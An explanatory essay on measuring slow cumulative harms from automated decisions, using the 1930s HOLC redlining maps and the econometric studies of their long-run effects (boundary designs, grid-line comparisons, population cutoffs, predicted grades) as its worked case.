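# Detecting slow cumulative harms from automated decisions decades after deployment

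## What a slow harm is and what is needed to measure one

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. The simplest calculate a points score that a clerk could add up on paper, and the most complex use AI models whose rules nobody wrote by hand. Lenders use them to approve and price loans, landlords to screen applicants, and many American courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again.

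Official definitions differ on how large a role software must play in a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to neural networks, including a score that an official merely sees before deciding. The California Privacy Protection Agency's definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Canadian definition is more useful for studying long-run harm because a score that only influences a loan officer's judgement can do a great deal of damage if it shifts thousands of judgements the same way.

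A slow cumulative harm is damage that is small in any one decision but grows large through repetition, feedback or time. Suppose a borrower's credit score falls just short of the best rate, so the loan costs a little more each month. The borrower misses a payment in a bad year, and the next application goes in with a lower score. Or suppose a screening report shows an old eviction case that the tenant won. The landlord picks someone else, and the family takes a flat an hour from work. In criminal justice, a judge influenced by a risk score might hold a defendant before trial. The defendant loses a job during three weeks in jail, and the next assessment counts the unemployment as a risk factor. These invented cases are ordinary, and a reviewer who looked at any one of the decisions might well approve it.

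The idea is older than the current generation of AI. *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a National Research Council report from the US National Academies, has a chapter on effects that build up across generations, across the stages of one process (hiring, then evaluation, then promotion), and from one area of life into another, as when housing determines schooling. As a made-up example of how effects build up across stages, suppose 95 percent of men and 93 percent of women pass each round of promotion. Researchers studying any single round would find a gap of two percentage points and probably call it minor, but after ten rounds about 60 percent of the men and 48 percent of the women would be left. This gap comes from repetition alone. The Council also describes feedback, in which one discriminatory decision raises the chance of the next, so the gap grows faster.

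The Council called its chapter speculative because hardly anyone had tried to estimate such effects. Sixteen years later, *Compounding Injustice* (2020), a paper on decisions about defendants, noted the same lack of estimates. It added that experiments on isolated decisions often underestimate inequity because they cannot capture how one decision affects the next.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why harms of this kind escape notice. There is often no single event or document to inspect. Other causes act at the same time, so it is hard to tell what the system contributed. Measuring the harm also requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and even then an average can hide a group that is doing badly. This position paper mainly discusses conversations with chatbots and offers no evidence that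 any particular harm has occurred, but the three difficulties apply at least as well to credit scores.

### Redlining, from the maps to the first national estimates

Economists have followed the effects of one government rating system over most of a century. Redlining is the refusal or restriction of credit because of the neighbourhood in which a person lives or wants to buy, even when that person would otherwise qualify. The name comes from maps on which a US agency marked in red the areas it rated riskiest. *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* (Hynsjö and Perdoni, 2024) treats those maps as an early data tool for speeding up mortgage decisions and as a forerunner of algorithmic decisions in housing. The comparison is fair up to a point, because local agents collected standard information, reduced it to one of four grades, and offered the grade as a guide to risk.

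The agency was the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, or HOLC. During the Depression roughly 40 percent of American home borrowers fell behind on their payments, and the federal government set up the HOLC on 13 June 1933 to buy loans that were heading for foreclosure and refinance them on easier terms. According to *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023), by the time the HOLC finished lending in June 1936 it had taken over more than a million loans, about a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country.

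The HOLC began the city survey that produced its maps in September 1935, when it had already made about 90 percent of its loans, so the grades can hardly have influenced its own lending. Any harm they did must have come through other people's use of them. By 1940 the agency had graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities, in principle every city with more than 40,000 residents. The grades ran from A (green) for the safest areas through B (blue) and C (yellow) to D (red). *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2017) quotes the official descriptions, which compared a B area to a 1935 car, still good but no longer what buyers with money wanted, and said a C area suffered from "infiltration of a lower grade population".

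Race was an explicit criterion. The survey forms asked about the arrival of Black and foreign-born families, and in Tacoma, Washington, the assessor wrote that one red area might have counted as a low yellow but for the Black and "low class Foreign" families living there. *Persistence of Prejudice* (Krimmel 2017) reports that across 52 cities, 86 percent of African Americans lived in red areas in 1940, compared with 35 percent of white people. Red areas were nonetheless mostly white. In the nine large cities that Fishback and colleagues examined, white families made up 92 percent of homeowners in red areas.

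A second agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), matters as much. It has insured private mortgages against default since 1934, and by 1949 its insurance covered more than a third of new US residential construction. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*, FHA staff concluded from the start that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood that was Black or might become so. The agency's 1938 manual warned underwriters about "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended deeds that barred other races from living in a property. The FHA also rated neighbourhoods on its own maps, which no longer exist, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022).

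Congress acted against redlining in four laws. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned discrimination in housing and mortgage lending, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 extended the ban to all creditors. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 grew out of public concern about credit shortages in certain city neighbourhoods, according to the CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) examination procedures* (2021). As the Minneapolis Fed's *Fair lending laws and the CRA* explains, it required certain lenders to report their applications and loans but did not regulate their lending practices. Community groups used the new data to argue that lenders were still redlining, and in 1977 the Community Reinvestment Act required regulators to assess whether banks were meeting the credit needs of the places where they did business.

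Almost nobody outside government saw the HOLC maps during these years. The historian Kenneth Jackson found the St. Louis map in 1976, according to the History News Network, and Gioielli (2022) writes that the maps had stayed largely secret until Jackson found them in the National Archives. Jackson published the discovery in 1980, but nobody produced a national causal estimate for another 36 years, partly because researchers first needed digital maps that they could overlay on census data. The University of Richmond's Mapping Inequality project digitized them. Appel and Nickerson (2016), in *Pockets of Poverty*, were among the first to use such maps, and Aaronson and colleagues and Krimmel followed in 2017. The three teams worked independently, and all found lasting damage to housing in the lower-graded areas. By 2016 the last of the four laws was already 39 years old, so Congress had chosen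 its remedies without a causal estimate.

### What would have happened otherwise

To measure the maps' effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same red areas if nobody had graded them. This unobserved alternative is the counterfactual. Comparing red and green areas would reveal little about the maps' effect because the red areas were poorer to begin with. Researchers approximate the counterfactual with a comparison group, people or places that did not receive the decision and that stand in for those that did.

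A good comparison group is easier to find in a natural experiment. This is when a rule, a date or an accident exposes similar people to different decisions without a researcher arranging it. The HOLC's population threshold is an example. A city of 41,000 got a map and a city of 39,000 generally did not, though the two need not have differed much in other ways.

The most common calculation with such a group is difference-in-differences, which is the change over time in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group. Suppose one side of a street had a D grade and the other a C, and home ownership changed as follows, in percent of households.

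| | Before the map | After the map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D side | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| C side | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| Gap (D minus C) | −10 | −14 | −4 |

The estimate is (35 − 40) − (49 − 50) = −5 − (−1) = −4 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the D side would attribute the full five-point fall to the grade, even though ownership also fell by one point across the street, where the grade was better. Comparing only the final figures would give a gap of 14 points, ten of which existed before the map. Difference-in-differences removes both errors. It relies on the assumption that without the D grade, ownership on that side would have fallen by one point, from 40% to 39%, as it did across the street, and compares that 39% with the actual 35%.

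The result depends on the assumption behind that 39. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test problems in causal inference, states the usual form of this assumption, which is that without the treatment, the average outcomes of the two groups would have followed parallel paths. The groups may start at different levels, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same.

A pre-trend is a gap that was already widening or narrowing before the decision system arrived, and it can badly bias the estimate. In the example, ownership ten years before the map might have been 43 percent on the D side and 50 percent on the C side, so the gap had already widened from seven points to ten by the time the map was drawn. If it would have widened by another three points over the following decade anyway, the grade accounts for only one of the four points.

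This problem occurs in the redlining data. Fishback and colleagues found that home values on the D side of lines between C and D areas were already falling relative to the C side between 1930 and 1940, a decade that was mostly over when the maps appeared. Aaronson and colleagues also found that near neighbours differed and were diverging before the maps. Krimmel, using coarser census-tract data, found no earlier divergence in home ownership or housing stock, but a slight one in racial composition. A researcher who ran the plain calculation on home values could therefore mistakenly blame the map for a decline that the map-makers had already seen.

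Parallel trends before the decision also do not prove that it caused a later difference. As *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out, earlier trends show only what happened before the treatment, and two groups can run parallel for years and then diverge for an unrelated reason. A longer study leaves more time for this to happen, for example through a motorway, a factory closure or a riot between 1940 and 1980. The decision may also affect the comparison group. If buyers who could not get a loan on the D side bought on the C side instead, the map is partly responsible for the figure of 49, and −4 overstates the net loss to the city.

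### Four requirements, and a score that leaves no trace

A long-run study needs a treatment record, a comparison group, later outcomes, and a key that joins them. The redlining researchers had all four, though they almost didn't have some of them.

The treatment record is the evidence of who received which decision, when, and from which system. Here that record is the maps, which survived because the government filed them carefully. They record each area's grade but not who was refused a loan. Krimmel found no historical data on individual loan approvals, so the study used neighbourhoods.

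The economists used streets across a boundary and cities without a map as comparison groups. Software may not leave any similar group to compare against. If every large lender adopts much the same score within a couple of years, the score may affect almost all borrowers.

Data on later outcomes came from the census, which recorded information about homes and households every ten years regardless of any interest in redlining. Aaronson and colleagues could therefore follow ownership, rents and racial composition from 1910 to 2010. Organisations that run decision systems rarely collect comparable data on the people they turn down.

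The key is whatever lets a researcher match an entry in one dataset to the right entry in another. For the maps it was location, which still took work to use. Hynsjö and Perdoni had to clean household addresses from each census and convert them to coordinates, and Krimmel needed a table linking the census tracts of 1930 and 1940 to those of 1970 and later. The matching was possible because houses and streets don't move. A boundary drawn in Baltimore in 1937 still runs between the same two blocks, regardless of who lives there now or what happened to the earlier residents.

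An automated score leaves no such physical trace. The person it describes may move, change names or die. The organisation that produced it can overwrite it, or delete it when a retention period ends, sometimes because privacy rules require deletion. Where the software only advises an official, the file may record the official's decision but not the score that prompted it. The software also changes. Under the Canadian directive, retraining a model does not count as a significant modification unless it significantly affects what the system can do, so two people who apply a year apart can be scored by different versions of a model under the same impact assessment.

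A study needs all four. A lender may have a perfect archive of its scores and know whom it refused in 2015, but without a lawful way to match those scores to later tax or census records, it cannot tell what happened to those people afterwards. A census office can see that some families fell behind, but its records don't include the scores they received.

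## Comparing the two sides of a 1930s map line

Where a HOLC line ran down the middle of a street, the families on either side shared the same shops, trams and employers, but one side had a worse grade. A boundary design compares close neighbours on the two sides of an administrative line, on the reasoning that little else should differ between them. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu, 2025) reviews more than 80 empirical papers that use this approach. The design is convincing when the line's position is close to arbitrary, but HOLC agents drew their lines between neighbourhoods they believed to be different.

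The final version of Aaronson and colleagues' study, published in 2021, is the most careful attempt so far to get round this problem. Most of the argument about what the maps did to neighbourhoods depends on whether their method works.

### From maps to strips of land

The team began with 149 digitised maps, which cover 17 of the country's 20 largest cities at the time, but not Los Angeles, Washington or Cincinnati. They marked out a strip a quarter of a mile deep on each side of every stretch of boundary at least a quarter of a mile long. That gave them 2,111 boundaries between D and C areas and 1,965 between C and B areas. There were too few A areas to study, and the team left out lines where the grade dropped by more than one step.

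They then filled the strips with census data for every decade from 1910 to 2010. For 1910 to 1940 they had the individual returns, and could match 60 to 80 percent of household heads with a recorded street address to a modern location. For 1950 to 1980 the finest available figures were for census tracts, which are much bigger than a city block and often bigger than a strip, so they averaged all the tracts that had at least 15 percent of their area inside a strip. From 1990 they could use census blocks of about 100 people each. The data are therefore coarsest in the middle decades, when the estimated effects are largest.

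### Why a plain comparison fails

The simplest version of the analysis is a difference-in-differences regression. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

y(g, b, t) = α(b) + γ(t) + δ · L(g) + β(t) · L(g) + ε(g, b, t)

Here y is an outcome, such as the percentage of residents who are Black, on side g of boundary b in census year t. L equals 1 on the lower-graded side and 0 on the other. The term α(b) is a separate constant for each boundary, so the regression compares only the two sides of the same line. The term γ(t) captures changes common to all the strips in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficients of interest are δ, the gap between the sides in 1930, and β(t), the change in that gap by year t. The baseline is 1930 because that was the last census before the maps.

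In 1930, the Black share of the population at boundaries between D and C areas was 6.2 percentage points higher on the D side, so δ is 6.2. By 1970 the gap was 11.3 points, so β(1970) is 5.1. If the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, a D grade raised the Black share by 5.1 points.

Earlier censuses contradict that assumption. The gap was 2.5 points in 1910 and 2.9 in 1920, then more than doubled to 6.2 by 1930, before the HOLC existed. This is unsurprising, since the agents' written notes cite this kind of change as a reason for a low grade. Comparing strips instead of whole neighbourhoods helps, because entire D and C neighbourhoods differed by 13.5 points in 1930. But narrower strips don't solve the problem, because the team found that for several outcomes the two sides already differed noticeably in 1930 even within a city block of the line.

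### Lines that nobody drew

The team's main solution was to find other places where the two sides had been diverging in the same way, but where the HOLC had drawn no line. They laid a grid of half-mile squares over each city, kept the grid segments that did not overlap with a real boundary, and drew a quarter-mile strip on each side of those segments. For the D-C analysis, they used only segments with D on both sides or C on both sides, and randomly picked one side to treat as the lower-graded one.

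Most grid lines are poor comparisons because they separate two similar groups of streets. So the team estimated a propensity score for every line, real or invented, which is the probability that a line with its characteristics would be a real HOLC boundary. They used a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, based on the gaps between the two sides in 1910, 1920 and 1930 in the Black share, Black and white population density, the foreign-born share, home ownership, mortgage holding, house values and rents, as far as each census recorded them.

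Each real boundary then got a weight of 1, and each grid line got a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is its propensity score. A grid line with p = 0.2 counts as 0.25 lines, and one with p = 0.8 counts as 4. The weighted group therefore consists mostly of grid lines that the HOLC might well have drawn, judging by the census. The D-C analysis of race has 1,134 real boundaries and 4,217 grid lines in 115 cities.

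The table gives Aaronson and colleagues' estimates of the gap in the Black share (lower-graded side minus higher-graded side, in percentage points). The last column is for a second method, explained below.

| Census | Real D-C lines | Weighted grid lines | Triple difference | Unlikely real lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 2.5 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1920 | 2.9 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1930 | 6.2 | 5.3 | baseline | 0.7 |
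| 1940 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 1970 | 11.3 | −0.7 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Up to 1930, the gap at the grid lines closely matches the gap at the real lines. After that, the gap at the real lines grows for four decades, while the gap at the grid lines has almost disappeared by 1960.

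The triple difference is the change since 1930 in the gap at real lines minus the same change at grid lines. For 1970 it is (11.3 − 6.2) − (−0.7 − 5.3) = 5.1 + 6.0 = 11.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17 points.

More than half of that estimate, 6.0 of the 11.1 points, comes from gaps closing at the grid lines, which exist only in the researchers' data. By 1990 the gap at real lines was 5.6 points, slightly smaller than in 1930, so the closing grid gaps account for all of that year's triple difference of 3.1 points. The estimates can still be right if the grid lines are a good guide to what would have happened without a map. In that case, the gaps at the real lines would have closed too, and the map kept them open. But this interpretation depends heavily on knowing why the grid gaps closed.

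### Why did the gaps at the grid lines close?

The gap along the grid lines may have shrunk by chance. The weights favour grid lines with a large gap in 1930. Some of those gaps reflected lasting differences, but others were flukes, such as a boarding house that happened to have twenty Black lodgers that year or a batch of addresses that the team couldn't place. A strip needed only three households on each side, so flukes could produce large gaps. Most flukes disappear by the next census, so the average gap would shrink even without a map, an effect called regression to the mean. If the flukes were confined to 1930, this can't fully explain the drop, because the gap would have returned to the roughly two points of 1910 and 1920 instead of falling to zero. But the 1910 and 1920 gaps also went into the weights, so they may also reflect some luck.

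The switch to tracts in 1950 may also have narrowed the measured gap at the grid lines, because a tract that lies across a line can supply the same average to both sides. That gap fell from 3.9 points to 0.9 in the decade when the data changed. The block figures from 1990 onwards are also small, so the gap did close eventually, but perhaps later than the table suggests. Tracts could also exaggerate the gaps at real lines, because they reach beyond the strips into the interiors of neighbourhoods, where the differences were bigger. Aaronson and colleagues reran the analysis with tracts in every year and still found larger gaps between 1950 and 1980 than before the maps. When they used the 1990 to 2010 data to correct for the difference between tracts and blocks, most of the mid-century estimates fell, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

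The worry that seems hardest to dismiss is how the grid lines were chosen. Each lies inside an area where HOLC agents, with advice from local brokers and appraisers, had considered both sides and given them the same grade. If the census shows a gap there, it is more likely to be small or temporary than a gap of the same measured size where the agents did draw a line. The team also tried using lines that HOLC agents drew between two areas of the same grade, and got similar though less precise results. This answers the objection that grid lines are artificial, but the agents had also judged the two sides of these lines equally risky.

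The estimated effect of the maps depends heavily on what would have happened at the real lines without them. If the gaps there would have closed as the grid gaps did, the effect in 1970 is 11.1 points. If they would have stayed at their 1930 level, it is 5.1. If they had kept widening at the 1920s pace of 3.3 points a decade, they would have reached 19.4 points by 1970, well above the actual 11.3, and the maps would appear to have done nothing to increase segregation. This last figure isn't a serious estimate, because it extends one decade's trend over four, but the census data before 1930 don't rule out any of the three scenarios.

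### Real lines that the model thought unlikely

The team's second method barely uses the grid lines. HOLC agents had to draw closed shapes, and not every side of a shape followed a real division between neighbourhoods. The notes for one D area in Chicago describe its eastern part as "not quite so heavily populated with foreign element", so the exact street chosen as the eastern edge may have been fairly arbitrary. To find such lines, the team took the half of the actual HOLC boundaries with the lowest propensity scores, meaning those least likely to be drawn according to the model, given the census data. For the Black share at D-C lines, this left 567 boundaries in 97 cities.

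At these lines the gap was below one point in 1910, 1920 and 1930. It grew to 4.1 points in 1950 and 9.1 in 1970 (standard error 2.1), then fell to 1.6 by 2010. From 1970 on, the gaps are close to the triple differences.

This largely answers the worry about chance at the grid lines. These real boundaries had no gap in 1930 that could shrink by itself, and the grid lines matter only because they helped to estimate the propensity scores. The gap at these boundaries grew by 8.4 points between 1930 and 1970, whereas growth at real boundaries accounts for only 5.1 of the 11.1 points in the main estimate.

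The same problem can also work in the opposite direction. Choosing real lines with small recorded gaps will include some where the census understated a larger true gap. Those recorded gaps would grow at the next census, which may explain part of the rise from 0.7 to 2.0 points by 1940, when the oldest maps were only about five years old. It's a poor explanation for a gap that was still growing thirty years later, because this kind of error should disappear within a census or so.

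What the agents knew may be a better explanation for the later gap. Someone who drew a line along a street where the census showed no difference may have been closing a shape, or may have known that the Black district a few blocks away was expanding towards that street, a process that takes decades. Most of the rise after 1950 came in the 1960s, when the gap went from 4.4 to 9.1 points. That is a long delay for a grade from the 1930s, and the standard errors are large enough that the jump could partly be noise. The decade also had riots, urban renewal and motorway building, which Aaronson and colleagues list among the other forces. They tried to isolate lines drawn only to close a shape, but ended up with too few to analyse. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback and colleagues note that this literature lacked a systematic account of how the agents had made the maps, and without one it's hard to say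 how many of the unlikely lines were arbitrary.

Both methods therefore assume that the agents couldn't predict a street's future any better than the census data allowed. If that holds, a D grade raised the Black share near the line by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points at the effect's peak. If the agents could predict better than that, the true figure is lower, and we can't determine by how much from the boundary data alone.

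### Ownership, house values and the yellow areas

The results for home ownership depend even more on the grid lines. After the maps were drawn, ownership at real D-C boundaries stayed about 3 to 4 percentage points higher on the C side through 1980, and the gap then shrank to 1 or 2 points. Because the gap across the grid lines closed quickly, the triple difference still gives a negative effect of about 4 points in 1980. The unlikely boundaries are better evidence for a negative effect because they also support it without relying on the grid lines.

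House values on the D side were 16 log points (about 15 percent) lower than on the C side in 1930. The gap grew to 27 log points (about 24 percent) by 1980 and was below 3 percent by 2010. The rent gap peaked earlier and declined steadily from 1950. At the grid lines, the gap in house values was indistinguishable from zero from 1950 to 1980. But census data on values and rents start in 1930, which gives only one reading before the maps. The weights could therefore match the size of the gap before the maps but not whether it was already growing or shrinking, so the estimate for house values is less certain than its small standard errors suggest.

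Aaronson and colleagues were the first to show that yellow (C) areas were also harmed, at their boundaries with blue (B) ones. In 1930, Black residents made up only 1.2 percent of the population on the C side and 0.8 percent on the B side, so the two sides had not already diverged racially. The gap in the Black share of residents reached about 4 points by 1950 and peaked at over 8 points in 1970, while the gap across the grid lines stayed flat. Homeownership was about 5.5 points lower on the C side in 1950 and 7 to 8 points lower from 1990 to 2010, long after the D-C gap had faded. House values on the C side were still about 7 percent lower in 2010.

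Some of that ownership gap existed before the maps. At the unlikely C-B boundaries, where there was almost no gap beforehand, the 2010 gap is 3.5 points, compared with 7.0 at all C-B boundaries. The method that best accounts for earlier differences therefore gives an estimate about half as large.

It is unclear why the harm was greater or longer-lasting in yellow (C) areas than in red (D) ones. Lenders may already have been avoiding the areas later marked red, so a low grade gave them new information only about the yellow ones. The Community Reinvestment Act may have steered loans towards the poorer red areas and missed the yellow ones, or the older buildings in red areas may have been cheaper to clear and redevelop. The team found no firm evidence for any of these explanations.

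With four outcomes, eight census years and two types of line, some estimates will look significant by luck. To guard against this, the team tested all the post-1930 estimates for each outcome together. This gave a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect. They then applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by four, the number of outcomes. The corrected values were as follows.

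| Outcome | D-C lines | C-B lines |
|---|---|---|
| Black share | 0.00009 | 0.088 |
| Home ownership | 0.077 | 0.0001 |
| House values | 0.00009 | 0.0094 |
| Rents | 0.0071 | 0.097 |

Five of the eight p-values are below the usual 5 percent threshold, and they would still be below it if multiplied by eight to allow for the two types of line. The evidence on race is strong at the edges of red areas and weak at the edges of yellow ones, while the reverse is true for ownership. But the correction accounts only for chance, and the p-values would also be small if well-informed HOLC agents had forecast the differences.

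### Were the two sides already different in 1940?

Appel and Nickerson had used a simpler method in 2016. They measured each census block's distance from the nearest HOLC line, fitted a smooth curve to house prices on each side, and looked for a gap between the curves at the line. In 1990, prices were 4.8 percent lower, or about $7,500 per home, just inside the worse-graded area. Excluding lines that coincided with rivers, railways and landmarks lowered the estimate slightly, to around 4 percent.

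Comparing the two sides of a line works if nothing else changed abruptly there when the HOLC drew it. To check this, Appel and Nickerson digitised 1940 census data on more than 190,000 city blocks. They found almost no abrupt differences at the lines in rents, racial composition, vacancy, disrepair or the number of households per building. Aaronson and colleagues disagree, because their data show clear differences at the lines in 1930. They also point out that Appel and Nickerson pooled all types of boundary and had no census data from before the maps.

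Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, examined home ownership, which is not among the 1940 checks that Appel and Nickerson describe. They traced the 1940 census blocks of Birmingham, Alabama, by hand and gave a block a grade if at least 80 percent of its area lay in zones with that grade. They then matched every block to the nearest block with the neighbouring grade, dropped pairs farther apart than a cutoff, which they varied from 100 to 600 metres, and joined the linked blocks into small clusters. At a cutoff of 500 metres, the comparison between D and C had 1,138 blocks in 183 clusters.

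Across all graded US cities in 2010, households in the lower-graded blocks of a cluster were between 2 and 13 percentage points less likely to own their home, depending on the grades and the cutoff. In Birmingham, the difference was already about 10 points in 1940. Cragun and Barnett conclude that studies comparing only the two sides today severely overestimate the maps' effect.

Birmingham's 10-point gap in home ownership in 1940 probably existed in large part before the HOLC made its maps, between 1935 and 1940. Ownership changes slowly, and a confidential map is unlikely to have produced so large a gap in a few years. Nationally, there was already a gap of 4.4 points at D-C boundaries in 1930, before any of the maps were made. Birmingham is one city and its gap may be unusually large. Still, I think simply comparing the two sides is no longer defensible for ownership. The same doubt applies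 to the 1990 house prices, because neighbourhoods with more owners tend to have higher prices.

The finding weakens Aaronson and colleagues' study less, because they assumed from the start that the two sides differed, but it does bear on their estimate for ownership. In Birmingham, as at their real D-C lines, an old gap in ownership persisted for decades. Whether the map sustained that gap depends, again, on whether it would have closed otherwise. Cragun and Barnett don't treat the change in the gap from 1940 to 2010 as an effect of the grades, because a general rise in housing inequality would widen such gaps with or without them.

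### What the strips leave out

A boundary study measures the difference between two strips of land, which may not match the map's effect on the whole city. When buyers choose the C side instead of the D side, the gap widens, but the city has as many owners as before. The gap can also miss a real loss. Suppose each strip has 100 households, 40 of them owners, and the map makes lenders more cautious about the whole district, so that each side loses five owners. The city has ten fewer owners, but the gap is still zero. A boundary estimate can therefore overstate or understate the total harm, and we can't tell which from the strips. Narrower strips make the neighbours more alike but also make it easier for buyers to choose the other side of the line. The team got broadly similar results when they halved the strips' depth to an eighth of a mile.

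The comparison also leaves out streets far from any boundary. A family in the middle of a large red area had no C-graded street nearby, and the effect there could have been much worse. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps account for 15 to 30 percent of the overall difference between D and C neighbourhoods in Black share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the difference in house values. They divided the effect near the unlikely lines by the gap between whole neighbourhoods, which is valid only if the effect deep inside a red area was the same as at its edge.

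The strips also contain different people in each census. On the D side of D-C lines, white residents left and Black residents arrived, while at C-B lines the change came entirely from Black families moving in. A higher Black share doesn't mean that the families who moved in were worse off than they would have been elsewhere, and lower rents hurt landlords but may have helped tenants. The boundary results are evidence of disinvestment and segregation in particular places, but much weaker evidence of what happened to the people who lived there when the agents visited.

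To estimate the maps' effect on whole cities without relying on where agents drew the lines, Aaronson and colleagues also compared small cities that the HOLC mapped with slightly smaller ones below its 40,000-population threshold.

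## Comparing mapped cities with cities left unmapped

The HOLC used a cutoff of 40,000 residents to decide which cities to map, so researchers can compare cities just above and just below it without relying on where agents drew their lines. An agent who foresaw a street's decline could draw a boundary along it but could not control the city's population. According to *The long run effects of de jure discrimination in the credit market* (Anders, 2023), the agency did not announce the cutoff, so a city just below it had no reason to inflate its population to get a map.

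### Fifty-three small cities

Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities that had 40,000 to 50,000 residents in 1930 with 26 unmapped cities that had 30,000 to 40,000. They excluded unmapped cities within 50 miles of a mapped one, in case a neighbour's map had affected them too. The average percentage of households that owned their homes changed as follows.

| | 1930 | 1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
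| Mapped cities | 48 | 55 | +7 |
| Unmapped cities | 46 | 58 | +12 |

The difference-in-differences is 7 − 12 = −5 percentage points. Ownership rose in both groups, so the estimated harm is slower growth in the mapped cities. This is close to the 4 and 4.5 points that the team's main boundary method gives for 1980. Because this comparison covers whole cities, it suggests that the boundary losses did not come only from buyers choosing the better side of a street. A city-wide loss is plausible because almost 90 percent of census tracts in the smaller mapped cities had a C or D grade.

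Housing in the mapped and unmapped cities followed similar paths from 1910 to 1940. After that, home ownership, house values and rents grew faster in the unmapped cities, and the gaps narrowed only in recent decades. The Black share of the population grew faster in the mapped cities, and that gap had not narrowed by 2010.

Larger towns might develop differently from smaller ones, so the team repeated the comparison at a placebo cutoff, a threshold where nothing happened. They compared 103 towns of 25,000 to 35,000 people with 257 towns of 15,000 to 25,000, none of them mapped as far as they could tell. House values, rents and the Black share showed no similar divergence, but ownership rose faster in the larger towns between 1950 and 1970. That is the opposite of the pattern at 40,000, so it can't explain the main result, but it shows that ownership trends can differ between towns of different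 sizes without any map. With only 53 cities in the main comparison, the 5-point estimate could easily be off by a point or two.

City averages also can't show the effect of a D grade, because unmapped cities have no D areas. Aaronson and colleagues tried to identify comparable areas with a regression that predicted each tract's grade from its census figures. The Black share of the population grew more in the predicted C and D areas of mapped cities than in those of unmapped cities, but the housing results were too imprecise to interpret.

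### Drawing the missing maps

Hynsjö and Perdoni compared 52 mapped cities of 40,000 to 60,000 people with 49 unmapped cities of 30,000 to 40,000. Phoenix had a map and Raleigh did not, so to learn what a D grade did in Phoenix, they needed to find the streets in Raleigh that HOLC agents would have graded D and coloured red.

They covered every city with a grid of hexagons, each about the size of a city block. A hexagon in a mapped city received a grade if one colour filled at least 75 percent of it. They then trained a random forest to predict these grades from the 1930 census. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than half of the families in a hexagon own a radio. A single tree tends to fit its training examples too closely, so the forest combines 500 trees. Each tree is trained on a random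 sample of the hexagons, and each of its questions uses one of 53 randomly chosen variables. The forest assigns the grade that the most trees predict.

The forest used 47 census variables, including race, birthplace, occupation, rents and house values. Most appeared several times, as averages for the hexagon, for its surroundings out to 500 and 1,500 metres, and for the city and county, for a total of 158 variables.

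Hynsjö and Perdoni tested the forest on a random quarter of the 164,447 hexagons, which they had held back from training. The forest graded 91 percent of them correctly. Grading every hexagon C would have been correct for 43 percent. An ordered logit, a conventional regression that adds up weighted characteristics and cuts the total into four grades, graded 63 percent of the same hexagons correctly. The table shows how much the forest relied on the surroundings.

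| Census information available to the forest | Correct grades (percent) |
|---|---|
| The hexagon only | 68 |
| The hexagon, city and county | 76 |
| The hexagon and its surroundings | 90 |
| All of these | 91 |

The jump from 68 to 90 percent makes sense because HOLC agents graded whole neighbourhoods rather than single blocks, but it also raises a doubt about the test. A held-back hexagon usually has neighbours in the training data, and adjacent hexagons have almost the same surroundings. The forest could therefore score well by recognising a particular district of Pittsburgh without learning how agents graded districts in general. In Raleigh it had no graded neighbours to recognise. Accuracy was still 90 percent in mapped cities with under 60,000 people, but those cities also had hexagons in the training data. A stricter test would train the forest on all mapped cities but one and predict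 the whole map of the remaining city. Accuracy would probably be lower, but that figure would be more relevant to the unmapped cities.

### What a grade did by 1940

With predicted grades for every city, Hynsjö and Perdoni ran a separate difference-in-differences for each grade:

Y = α · M + γ · P + β · M · P + controls

Y is an outcome in a hexagon, M is 1 in a mapped city, and P is 1 after the maps. For hexagons with a predicted D, β is how much more the outcome changed in mapped cities than in unmapped ones. It compares a D grade with no map at all, so unlike a boundary estimate, it would include harm that a grade did to both sides of a street. The estimates for 1940 are below.

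| Predicted grade | Black share (points) | Home ownership (points) | House values (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +8.0 | +11 |
| B | +0.3 | +1.0 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −1.0 | −5 |
| D | +1.3 | −1.2 | −8 |

The results for A areas are unreliable because those areas made up only about 3 percent of the sample and were already on different paths before 1930. For B, C and D areas, home ownership had moved roughly in parallel since 1910. House values can't be checked this way because the census has no data on them before 1930. Hynsjö and Perdoni also tried seven false cutoffs between 50,000 and 80,000 people and found no consistent differences between the larger and smaller cities.

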